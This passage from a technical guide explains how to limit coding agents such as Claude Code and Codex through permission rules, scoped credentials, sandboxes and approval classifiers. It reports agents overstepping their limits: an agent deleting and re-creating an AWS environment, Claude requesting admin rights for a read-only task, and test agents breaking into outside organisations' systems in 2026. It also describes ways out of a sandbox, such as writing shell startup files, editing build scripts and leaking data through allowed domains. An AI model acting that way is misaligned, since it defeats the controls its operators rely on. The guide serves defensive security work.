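The built-in hard deny covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this anyway must leave auto mode or run the command personally. A hard deny is written in ordinary language, so it works only if the reviewing model recognises that an action falls under it. A deny rule in the permission settings blocks every command that fits its pattern, but it misses other commands that do the same thing. An organisation can reasonably use both for an action that must never happen.

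Administrators can put rules in managed settings, which users, projects and command-line options cannot override. They can also make managed settings the only source of permission rules, or disable bypassPermissions. Codex has an equivalent requirements file, which OpenAI uses to keep its staff's agents inside a sandbox. Without managed settings or a business login, an add-on the user installed can approve a call that a deny rule would block.

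An organisation can add a soft deny to auto mode through managed settings, but a developer's own allow entry can override it. Anthropic therefore directs administrators to use managed deny rules for any restriction that must apply regardless of what a developer configures.

A repository can also contain permission settings, which creates a risk when strangers contribute to it. Claude Code applies a project's deny and ask rules immediately, since they only restrict the agent, but applies its allow rules only after the user agrees to trust the folder. Auto mode's reviewer ignores any rules written for it in a project's settings files, because otherwise a contributor could add an exception and wait for the maintainer to download it.

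### Credentials that belong to the agent

A CLI agent often works with its user's credentials. The services it contacts then cannot distinguish its actions from the user's, and nobody can revoke its access without also locking out the user. A separate account for the agent solves both problems. It also lets the maintainer start the agent with no permissions and add only those the task needs.

A short lifetime limits how long a stolen token is useful. It does less to limit damage from an agent's own mistakes, because an agent can delete a database within a minute of receiving an hour-long token. Tokens therefore need narrow permissions as well as short lifetimes.

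Two standards from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, help with delegation. Both extend OAuth, a system through which a user can let one program act on another service without giving it a password. The first, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (2020), can work as follows for an agent:

1. The agent's software sends two tokens to an authorization server, the service that issues them. One token represents the maintainer and the other represents the agent.
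2. The server checks both tokens and decides what access to give.
3. The server issues a new token, which can be valid for a single service, carry fewer rights than the maintainer's and name the agent as the party acting for the maintainer.
4. The receiving service can use both identities when it decides whether to accept a request, and can record both in its log.

This partly solves the problem Hardy described in the compiler case, but an agent that follows a planted instruction can still misuse the new token's rights.

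The second standard, OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests (2023), makes those rights more precise. Ordinary OAuth describes access with short labels such as "write". Under the newer standard, a program can send a structured description of the type of access, the actions and the resources. In the package example, it could request permission to open a pull request in one named repository from the branch `fix-date-only`. The standard supplies only the format, so the code-hosting service would have to support such a request and enforce its details. If a service issues only broad tokens, the maintainer cannot narrow them this way.

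### Two cases of excess rights

At Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to assign a cloud role that gives full administrative control of the account. A reviewing model blocked the command because the role did not match the request, according to Anthropic.

Anthropic's account implies that the credential in that session could have granted the role. If so, the agent effectively had administrative rights already, since an identity that can grant a role can also gain its permissions. A credential that could assign only the billing role would have made the mistake impossible.

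In the second case, which did cause damage, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, went down in December 2025 after an engineer used Kiro, the company's coding agent. The Financial Times, citing four unnamed people, reported a 13-hour interruption, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. One of the four said engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention. The agent decided to "delete and re-create the environment", according to the Financial Times account in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

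Amazon disputes that AI caused the outage. It blames a user error, a misconfigured role, and says any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. The outage affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon also says the newspaper's report of a second event affecting AWS is entirely false. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that, by default, Kiro requests authorisation before any action.

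The two accounts disagree about blame, but in both the agent had more access than it should have had. According to employees in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, a forum copy of the newspaper's text, the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. Amazon is right that a person with that role could also have deleted the environment. However, an engineer's unused permissions may do no harm for years, while an agent may try any available route to finish its task. This is a reason to give an agent fewer permissions than its operator, even if the operator's own permissions are correct.

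Amazon afterwards required peer review for access to production, the systems that customers use. This separates duties between people but does not by itself reduce the role's permissions.

### The narrowest workable scope for the package example

A scope is too wide if the maintainer can remove something from it and the agent can still do the task. Applying that test to the package contract gives the following scope:

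| Access | What the agent gets | What breaks if the scope is narrower |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The whole repository | The agent cannot see which other functions rely on `parseDate`, so it cannot tell whether the fix would break them. |
| Editing | `src/parse-date.js`, `test/date-only.test.js` and `CHANGELOG.md` | Without the test file, the agent cannot write the test that the contract requires. |
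| Commands | `npm ci`, which installs the listed dependencies; `npm test`; and the git commands that create a branch and save changes to it | Without `npm ci`, a fresh copy of the project lacks the packages that its tests need. |
| Opening the pull request | `git push` and `gh pr create`, each under an ask rule | If a deny rule covers either command, the maintainer must do that step by hand. |
| Code-hosting credential | A short-lived token for the agent's own account, which can write only to its own copy of the repository | With a read-only token, the agent can finish the fix but cannot submit it. |
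| npm credential | None | Nothing. The agent can download public packages and run the tests without one. |

The agent's account needs no write access to the original repository, because a public project can accept pull requests from other people's copies. Without write access, the agent cannot merge its own work even if every command rule fails.

The ask rules exist because the contract permits the pull request only after the success checks pass, and matching the pattern `gh pr create` doesn't show whether they passed.

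Some limits that seem harmless interfere with ordinary work. By default, OpenAI makes the `.git` folder read-only in Codex's sandbox. Git stores a project's history there, so an agent has to ask for more access to make a commit.

The table still has a gap that better command rules cannot close. The agent may edit a test file and run `npm test`, so it can run any JavaScript it writes, which is almost as broad as permission to run `node`. The maintainer cannot remove either permission, because the agent has to write and run a test to show that the bug is fixed. A deny rule on the file that holds the maintainer's npm token would not stop a test script from opening that file. The maintainer must therefore keep the token off the machine or use a sandbox that blocks the agent's programs from reading it.

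### Measuring excess permission

Security tests for agents usually count successful attacks and completed ordinary tasks, so they miss dangerous permissions that the agent happened not to use. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures these permissions by presenting a security control with tool calls that the agent never made and recording which ones the control would have allowed.

In one banking example, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and update the rent payment, but the notice contains a planted instruction to redirect a different payment to an attacker. A rule that allows the tool by name permits both the legitimate call and the attacker's, because they use the same tool and differ only in their arguments, the details that the agent fills in.

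Ajar generates needed and unneeded calls for each task and calculates two scores:

leakage = weight of the unneeded calls allowed ÷ weight of all unneeded calls offered

sufficiency = share of the required calls allowed, averaged over tasks

The weights reflect possible harm. They are 1 for a reversible read of the user's own data, 3 for a reversible action that affects someone else, 9 for an irreversible action that affects only the user, and 27 for an irreversible action that affects other people or money. Suppose the unneeded actions are two reads of the user's own data and one irreversible money transfer, with a total weight of 29. A control's leakage is 2/29, or about 0.07, if it allows only the reads, and 27/29, or about 0.93, if it allows only the transfer. A control that blocks everything has zero leakage but also zero sufficiency.

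Sharma and colleagues applied this method to 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office work. They tested five controls:

- Progent writes a list of permitted tools and arguments for each task and updates it as results arrive.
- AC4A writes one access policy per task.
- CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from.
- Permission Assistant predicts whether the user would permit a call.
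- Claude Code's auto mode has a model judge each action.

The table gives the results with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the policies or making the decisions, together with two reference points.

| Control | Leakage | Sufficiency | Tasks completed without the control | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: required tools, any arguments | 0.355 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Reference: required tools, exact arguments | 0.002 | 0.91 | – | – |
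| Permission Assistant | 0.081 | 0.96 | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.090 | 0.70 | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 0.103 | 0.90 | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 0.111 | 0.72 | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 0.301 | – | 92.4% | 89.0% |

Progent and AC4A have almost the same leakage, yet the agent completed 87.6 percent of the tasks under Progent and only 50.5 percent under AC4A. Completing more tasks therefore does not necessarily require more excess permission. The reference with exact arguments supports this, although writing it requires knowing the right calls in advance, which nobody does at the start of a real task.

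Auto mode's high leakage needs careful interpretation. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and many unneeded calls are none of these. Its leakage rises to 0.537 without the weights, so it tends to allow the milder calls. Sharma and colleagues could score it only on calls that its agent issued, and they presented those calls without the task's earlier steps.

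The other four controls are too close to rank with confidence because the uncertainty ranges of their leakage scores overlap. AgentDojo's own checks confirm only 27 percent of the labels that mark a call as needed or unneeded. The rest come from Ajar's rules for building the tests.

### Counting a refusal only if the permitted use survives

Leakage and sufficiency are separate averages, so a control can do well on both and still fail to distinguish a forbidden use from a similar permitted one. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, test the two uses as a pair:

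C = (1 − D) × A

D is 1 if the forbidden use goes ahead, and A is 1 if the authorised use completes. Otherwise, each is 0. The control succeeds, with C equal to 1, only when it stops the forbidden use and allows the authorised one, so a control that blocks everything or allows everything scores 0.

The main experiment used teams of agents in which each agent held part of a protected record. For example, if one message contains "12" and another contains "34", neither reveals the access code 1234, but an agent that receives both can assemble it. The control allowed 413 of 480 forbidden uses when it examined each message separately, and none when it examined the messages together. With either method, the agents completed 459 of 480 authorised uses.

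The figure of 413 depends partly on the design choice to let an action proceed when the control could not identify the record. A control that blocked every such action would have stopped these uses too, but it could also have blocked authorised ones, which the paired score would have shown.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues paired similar records, one authorised and one forbidden. A control that recognised only the type of sensitive data usually withheld the forbidden record, but it never handled both records in a pair correctly because it failed to let the authorised one through. When the researchers tied permission to the particular record and had ordinary software enforce it, the system handled both correctly in about 99 percent of pairs.

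Another test used 24 scenarios adapted from AgentDojo. The agent carried out the forbidden action in 21 of them without the control and in none with it. The control also raised the number of scenarios in which the agent completed the user's task properly from 9 to 21. In one scenario, the agent created a calendar event with or without the control, but without it the agent also forwarded a private email, which the benchmark counted as a failure.

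These constructed tests do not measure how often agents combine information in forbidden ways in ordinary work, and the last used only Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a smaller experiment where agents wrote their own messages, the control blocked all three forbidden uses that arose. However, the agents completed only 15 of 60 authorised uses, mainly because they failed to reassemble the records or finish the task.

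The maintainer can apply the same paired test to the package scope. On a disposable project, the agent should be able to open a pull request but not upload a release. If it can't open the pull request either, the refused upload is weak evidence that the scope works.

### Whether narrow scopes survive daily use

A scope can fail because its users get tired of it, even if it passes every test. Each new tool or dependency may require another rule, and a developer with a deadline can end the interruptions by allowing everything. The June 2026 figures are consistent with this, but they show only that broad rules are common, not why people wrote them. Two companies describe the problem in Anthropic's announcement. Gusto adopted auto mode because repeated prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks altogether. Garner Health gave it to all 550 employees, and its development process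 no longer depends on hand-maintained lists of allowed commands. Anthropic chose both examples to promote the feature, but the complaint is plausible.

The objection is strongest against long lists of permitted commands. These lists need constant attention, and even a careful one can let the agent run its own code, as the package example shows. Narrow credentials take some effort to set up and renew, but they rarely interrupt the work. The agent doesn't need the npm token to fix the parser, so withholding it doesn't inconvenience the maintainer.

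Software can take over part of the upkeep. In Ajar's tests, a model generated Progent's policies, and the agent completed as many tasks with them as without them. When Sharma and colleagues stopped Progent from updating its policy during the task, leakage rose from 0.103 to 0.161 while sufficiency barely changed. A scope that narrows during the task can therefore be tighter without blocking more of what the agent needs. However, a model also generated AC4A's policies, and the agent completed more than a third fewer tasks with them. Every control in the study also made some different decisions when a run was repeated with identical input, so someone still has to check a generated scope before relying on it.

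For a small project, strict credentials and only a few command rules will probably work best. The rules also need clearing out occasionally, because when a user answers "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code typically saves a rule that applies to every later session in the repository. A permission that made sense for one bug fix then still applies to future work the maintainer didn't foresee.

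## Sandboxes: limits on files and network

Under the package scope, the agent's own test script could still open the file that holds the maintainer's npm token. A sandbox can prevent this by limiting the files and network addresses that a process (a running program) can reach.

A permission determines whether the agent may try an action, and a sandbox limits what the action can do while it runs. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the operating system therefore enforces these limits even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests. For example, if the maintainer allows `npm test` but the sandbox hides the token file, the test cannot open that file.

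Permissions are still necessary inside a sandbox. An agent that can write to the project can delete everything in it without leaving the sandbox, but a deny rule might block the delete command.

### Why files and network need separate limits

File isolation limits which files a process can read or change, and network isolation limits which addresses it can contact. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox needs both, because an agent under an attacker's influence can exploit the lack of either one to get around the other.

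If the sandbox lets the agent write files only inside the project but leaves the network open, a planted instruction could make the agent read the maintainer's keys and send them to a stranger. Stopping the agent from reading outside the project would protect the keys, but the agent could still send out any private code inside the project.

Suppose a sandbox blocks network access but lets the agent write to any file. The agent could add a command to a shell startup file, and the next time the user opened a terminal, that command would run outside the sandbox with full network access.

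File isolation can limit both reading and writing, but the common defaults restrict writing much more. Programs need to read libraries and settings from all over a computer, so strict limits on reading break more programs than strict limits on writing. With these defaults, the network limit is the main protection against secrets leaving the machine.

### How the operating system enforces the limits

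To open a file or a network connection, a program must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A sandboxing tool sets limits before a command starts, and the kernel applies them to the command and every process it starts. A script that `npm test` runs therefore has the same limits as `npm test` itself.

On macOS, Claude Code and Codex both use Seatbelt, which is built into the operating system. A Seatbelt profile is a set of rules about which operations a process may perform. Codex starts each command with a profile that matches the user's chosen mode, and the kernel blocks operations that the profile does not permit.

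On Linux, both products use bubblewrap, which gives a process its own view of the file system, where some folders are writable, some are read-only and others are missing. Bubblewrap depends on a kernel feature called user namespaces, which some systems restrict. On Ubuntu 24.04, for example, the user may have to change a security setting before bubblewrap will work.

Two other Linux mechanisms, seccomp and Landlock, fill gaps. Seccomp filters system calls by type. Claude Code can use it to block Unix domain sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. One such socket controls Docker, a program that runs containers, and a process that can use that socket effectively has access to the whole machine. The filter is optional in Claude Code, so a user has to check that it is present. Landlock lets a process permanently give up access to files before it runs untrusted code. Codex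 can fall back on Landlock when its preferred mechanism is unavailable, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*.

Cutting off the network entirely is simple, but letting an agent download from npm and nowhere else takes a proxy, a program that passes on other programs' network traffic. In Claude Code, the proxy works as follows:

1. The sandbox closes every direct route to the network and leaves one connection, to a proxy that runs outside the sandbox.
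2. A program inside asks the proxy to connect it to a named site, such as `registry.npmjs.org`.
3. The proxy looks for that name on the list of allowed domains.
4. If the name is there, the proxy makes the connection. If not, Claude Code asks the user, or refuses outright if an administrator has locked the list.

This proxy relies on the site name the program supplies and does not decrypt the traffic, so Anthropic warns that code inside the sandbox may be able to reach sites not on the list. An organisation that needs a stronger guarantee can instead use a proxy that decrypts and inspects each request.

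Containers and virtual machines enclose the whole agent. A container has its own files and network settings but shares the host computer's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can expose the host. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, and Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes it as the strongest separation available.

Sandboxing the whole agent covers more of its activity than sandboxing only its shell commands. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but the agent's file-editing tools follow permission rules instead, and the helper programs that connect it to other services run unrestricted on the host. Anthropic therefore considers the built-in sandbox insufficient for fully unattended work. It tells users who skip permission prompts to run the entire agent in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which applies Seatbelt or bubblewrap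 to the whole program.

A container protects only what is kept outside it. OpenAI warns that if Codex has full access inside a development container, a malicious project can send out anything in the container, including Codex's credentials.

### Defaults in Claude Code and Codex

Codex has three common sandbox modes, which OpenAI's *Sandbox* defines:

- In `read-only` mode, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands.
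- In `workspace-write` mode, Codex can read files, edit within the workspace and run routine commands there. It needs approval to go further.
- In `danger-full-access` mode, Codex has no file or network limits.

A separate approval policy determines when Codex stops to ask for approval. The risk of setting it to `never` depends on the sandbox mode. With `workspace-write`, Codex never asks but is still confined to the workspace, whereas `danger-full-access` removes that limit too.

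On a user's own machine, the two products start from different positions:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| At first launch | The sandbox is off until the user turns it on. | The sandbox is on in the default permissions mode. |
| Writing | The current folder and its subfolders | The workspace and temporary folders, except for protected folders such as `.git` |
| Reading | The whole computer, apart from certain denied folders | Not confined to the workspace unless the user adds a restriction |
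| Network | No domains at first, with a prompt for each new one | Off, with a prompt when a command needs it |
| If the limits cannot be enforced | Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without a sandbox. | On macOS, Codex refuses to run the command. |

Codex is safer by default because it sandboxes the agent without any setup. Turning on Claude Code's sandbox narrows the difference, but its default settings still let the agent's test read the maintainer's npm token, which npm normally keeps in the home folder.

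The network limit does not make up for this if the agent needs to install dependencies, because the maintainer then has to allow npm's registry, which accepts uploads at the same address. A test script could then publish the package if npm accepted the token without a further check. A deny rule on `npm publish` would not stop a script that contacted the registry directly.

The maintainer can close this gap by hiding the home folder. In the project's settings file for Claude Code, that takes a few lines:

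```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["."]
    }
  }
}
```

The `failIfUnavailable` line makes Claude Code stop if the sandbox cannot start. The last two settings block reading everywhere in the home folder except the project. The maintainer may also have to allow reading in the folders that hold Node and npm's cache. Allowing access to the registry is much less risky when the token can't be read.

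Hiding the file doesn't protect a token stored in an environment variable, a named value that programs inherit when they start. Sandboxed commands receive Claude Code's environment variables by default, so the maintainer should remove any credentials from them first.

This sandbox blocks access to the network address and credential needed to open the pull request. When a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may ask for approval to run it again outside the sandbox. This fits the package scope for `git push` and `gh pr create`, since ask rules already require approval for both commands. An administrator can disable running commands outside the sandbox, and the maintainer would then push the branch by hand.

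### Codex cloud's two phases

Codex's cloud version splits each task into a setup phase and an agent phase, and only the first has secrets and, by default, internet access. Following the steps in OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, the package example would run like this:

1. Codex creates a container and copies in the repository at the branch the maintainer selected.
2. The setup phase begins. Codex installs the project's dependencies from npm over the internet. A private project might need a secret to download them, but this package does not, so the maintainer configures none.
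3. The setup phase ends. Codex removes any secrets and turns off internet access.
4. The agent phase begins. The agent reads the code and the rules file, writes the test, edits the parser and runs the tests. It cannot open the bug report online, so the maintainer has put the relevant facts in the task contract.
5. The agent finishes, and Codex shows its answer with a list of the changed lines. The maintainer reads the changes and opens the pull request.
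6. The maintainer later makes the npm release from another machine. The npm token never enters the container.

The agent never has internet access and a secret at the same time. If someone planted an instruction in a dependency's documentation, the agent might follow it, but it would lack either a secret to send or a connection to send it over.

The separation protects secrets from the agent but not from the dependencies. An npm package can include an installation script, which would run in the setup phase with internet access and any secrets present. A maintainer who needs a secret during setup should therefore choose one that only allows downloads.

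Environment variables, unlike secrets, remain for the whole task. A variable can therefore set the container's clock to New York time, which the date bug requires, but it is a bad place for a token. A setup script could still expose a secret by copying it into a file that remains when the agent starts. Codex can keep a container's state for up to 12 hours, and for business customers, everyone with access to the environment shares that stored state.

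Some tasks need the internet during the agent phase. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a preset allowlist of about 70 domains from which developers commonly download software. The list includes npmjs.org and github.com, where anyone with an account can also publish. The user can restrict the agent to three types of web request that retrieve information, which would block an npm upload. Data could still leak, because even a request for a page can carry data in its address.

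Anthropic's cloud service controls GitHub access more precisely. It keeps the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine and gives the agent a limited credential that works only with a proxy. When the agent pushes a change, the proxy checks the destination, including the branch, and only then adds the real token and forwards the request. A list of domains could not do this, because pushes to every branch go to the same address. OpenAI recommends a similar arrangement to developers who build their own agents, in which a broker outside the agent's environment adds secrets to approved requests.

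### What the 84 percent figure measures

A sandbox can also reduce how often an agent interrupts its user. In Claude Code's auto-allow mode, commands that stay inside the sandbox run without a prompt. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing "safely reduces permission prompts by 84%" in its internal use.

The figure measures prompts, not harm. Turning off every prompt would reduce them by 100 percent and make the work more dangerous. To support the word "safely", Anthropic would need to compare how many damaging actions went through with and without the sandbox, and it published no such comparison. Its argument for safety is reasonable, but it is based on the design of the boundary rather than on measured results.

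Anthropic also did not report how many people or sessions it counted, over what period, or what kinds of work they involved. A team that mostly runs local tests would probably avoid more prompts than one that constantly contacts new services. The figure does not show whether people read the remaining 16 prompts more carefully.

In October 2025, Claude Code asked the user for permission before most edits and commands. Auto mode now sends many of those decisions to a second model, so adding a sandbox today may reduce permission prompts much less than it did then. The stronger reason to add one is that it limits the damage when the second model wrongly allows a command.

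### What a sandbox lets through

Anthropic's 2025 announcement also claimed that with sandboxing "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". The company's current documentation says that a sandbox reduces risk but is not a complete boundary. The later position is easier to defend, because an agent can do harm without leaving its sandbox.

Data can leave the sandbox through an allowed address. If the maintainer allows github.com so that the agent can reach the project's repository, the agent can also reach millions of other repositories, including some that belong to strangers. OpenAI similarly says that its own domain rules limit where traffic goes but do not establish that a destination is trustworthy. Allowing only a few narrow domains reduces the risk, though less than keeping private data out of the sandbox. Even when the sandbox is sealed, the files the agent reads go to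 the model's provider as part of the prompt.

A sandbox also cannot protect a project that the agent has to edit, so the agent could delete existing tests or overwrite good code. Version control can restore earlier work as long as the agent cannot damage the history. Codex helps prevent such damage by making the `.git` folder read-only.

A less obvious danger is that an agent can edit files that later run outside the sandbox. In a JavaScript project, for example, `package.json` lists the commands npm runs for tasks such as testing, and an agent could change one of them without leaving the sandbox. If the maintainer then ran `npm test` in an ordinary terminal, the new command would have access to the whole machine, including the npm token. Both vendors block writes to their own settings, because an agent could otherwise loosen its limits for the next session. They cannot block changes to every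 build script, because editing build scripts is ordinary programming work. The maintainer should therefore read the changes before running anything from the agent's branch outside the sandbox.

Finally, a sandbox does not check whether permitted work is correct. A parser that handled New York correctly but moved every date in Tokyo by a day would not break any limit on files or network. The contract's tests and whoever reviews the pull request need to catch that fault.

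### Boundaries that agents crossed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents under test had acted on systems outside the test. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and other companies' environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI paused research runs that could execute code or reach the internet and began to require stronger isolation. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. It stopped its cybersecurity tests and promised more monitoring and stricter checks on outside suppliers. At AISI, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs,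 and AISI contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it.

The boundaries failed for different reasons. OpenAI's models defeated its boundary. Anthropic's boundary was misconfigured. The model was told it had no internet access, but the machines were connected. AISI had no network boundary because the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access, as Cyber Daily reported. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper, which says that the attempts were unsuccessful and that AISI knows of no real-world harm.

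Anthropic itself drew the contrast with OpenAI, and the comparison favors Anthropic, but it matters in practice because each failure needs a different remedy. Checking OpenAI's settings might not have revealed a problem. Protection against a defeated boundary comes from stronger isolation, a second boundary outside the first, and as few credentials as possible within the agent's reach.

A misconfigured boundary is easier to fix but can go unnoticed for a long time, because an open connection produces no error message. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, but the company didn't find it until July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had reached real systems. A simple attempt to connect from the test machines could have revealed the problem before the first run.

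Teams that deliberately give an agent internet access, as AISI does, can either allow fewer destinations or have someone watch what the agent does there.

These cases do not show how often a coding agent would leave its sandbox, because the tests asked models to break into computer systems and the developers had switched off some of the usual safeguards. The misconfiguration is the case most relevant to ordinary users, who can make the same mistake in less dangerous work. For example, a developer who overlooks Claude Code's warning about a missing component may work for months without the sandbox they think they have.

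The maintainer can check for this in a few minutes, using a harmless file as a stand-in for the token. Codex has a command that runs any single program under its sandbox, and in Claude Code the maintainer can ask the agent to make the attempts. A program inside the sandbox should be unable to read the file or contact a site not on the list, but it should still be able to run the package's tests. If the tests fail too, the sandbox may simply be broken, and someone will probably turn it off to get the work done.

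## Approving single actions: people and classifiers

Some of an agent's actions must cross the sandbox boundary. In the package example, the agent cannot push its branch or open the pull request from inside the sandbox, so a person or a second model must decide whether to allow each attempt.

Approving an action means allowing one tool call, with its exact arguments, at one moment. Consent to the task is broader, because the user agrees that the agent should pursue a goal on certain terms. Neither implies the other. A maintainer can ask for a bug fix without approving a force-push, or allow one push without agreeing to every later one. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) treats the two as separate standards. Booking an airport ride may be part of the task, but the user may still want the agent to ask before it spends the money.

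Approval also differs from code review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, recommends that teams treat the two as separate checks. The changed lines in a pull request would not show a reviewer that the agent had deleted a shared branch along the way.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention from answering many approval prompts. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code's users approved 93 percent of prompts. By August the figure was 97 percent, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

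A high approval rate alone does not establish that users are approving carelessly. If 97 of every 100 prompts are for harmless commands, a careful user will approve those 97. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which does not get tired, approves about 99 percent of requests. Anthropic's finding that users reject plans far more often than single commands is better evidence, because it shows that they are willing to refuse when they have something they can judge.

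A command is often hard to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some overlap. A prompt for `python3 setup.py`, for instance, does not show the code in the script, so being well rested would not help a user judge it.

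### The study of 1,053 testers

Measuring attention directly requires showing people a prompt they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, telling them it was a coding study. Partway through each session, which ran in an environment built for the study, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

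The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), and auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89 percent). The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the overlap follows by subtraction:

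| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a tester or the classifier could block a command, the two together would have stopped 943, only 6 more than the classifier alone. Testers in this study were less likely to block the commands that the classifier missed, stopping 5 percent of them compared with 15 percent of those it caught.

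These numbers may not apply directly to working developers. Anthropic designed the study and published it to support a product decision, so it had an interest in the result. The testers had none of their own work at stake, which may have made them careless. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. The decline over a session could partly reflect differences between testers who saw many prompts and those who saw few.

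Anthropic published no rate of mistaken refusals from the study. This is a more basic gap because a reviewer that refused every command would have scored 1,053 out of 1,053. The classifier's false-block rate comes from a separate test on different data.

Yan found much better human performance in a smaller, independent study. The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 people who approved each action individually blocked 59.6 percent of those 7. They read plain-language descriptions, such as a request to buy a $25 lounge pass, and spent about two and a half minutes in total making decisions. More than one in three prompts also needed a refusal. Such prompts are rare in ordinary coding work, and people tend to become less attentive when almost every answer is yes.

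For another 44 participants, a model reviewed the actions first and sent only the doubtful ones to the person. It referred all 7 excessive actions, but participants approved them 46 percent of the time. Some of those approvals may have been reasonable, since a person can welcome an action they did not ask for. For example, most participants who saw a request to call the airport to confirm the flight allowed it. Even so, referring an excessive action to a person stops it only if the person rejects it.

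Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. These figures do not measure how often such harm occurs in ordinary use, because they cover only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

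### How auto mode reviews an action

Auto mode sends only part of an agent's activity to the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and the company's March description, a tool call goes through these steps:

1. The harness applies the user's permission rules. In most cases, a call that matches one of them does not reach the classifier.
2. File reads and edits inside the working folder go ahead without review, because the user can inspect and reverse the edits through version control. Edits to protected files, such as Claude Code's own settings, are an exception.
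3. Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier. In the first stage, the model gives a one-word answer and has instructions to block if in doubt. If it sees no problem, the call runs.
4. If the first stage flags the call, the same model considers the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides.
5. If the second stage also blocks the call, the agent learns of the refusal and looks for a safer way to continue.
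6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets approval prompts again. Any allowed action resets the count of three.

The last step requires a user to be present. In March, Anthropic wrote that an unattended run would end when it reached either limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action does not run but the agent keeps working. Anyone who relied on the limit to stop an unattended agent now needs another way to stop it.

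The classifier receives the user's messages, the contents of CLAUDE.md and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a claim such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier" cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, where planted instructions would appear. If a file contains an instruction to send the project's secrets to a web address, the classifier never reads the file, but it can see that the user did not ask for the upload. A separate check scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything suspicious.

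If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, a classifier without the agent's messages and tool results can't tell whether the agent found the job in a search or made it up. But when Anthropic added those messages and results, the classifier did worse on the test of overeager actions. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

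The classifier also treats a limit stated in conversation, such as "don't push", as a reason to block. It reads that limit from the session's history each time, so the limit, unlike a deny rule, can disappear when the harness shortens a long history.

In the package example, the classifier would review few actions. It doesn't review the agent's edits to the parser, or `npm test` if the maintainer has a rule allowing exactly that command. The ask rules require the maintainer's approval for `git push` and `gh pr create`. Without them, auto mode would by default let the agent open a pull request that matched the maintainer's request, and the first publication would happen without a person's approval.

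### Why the classifier misses dangerous actions

Anthropic tested the March version of the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to an outside destination.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data transfers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

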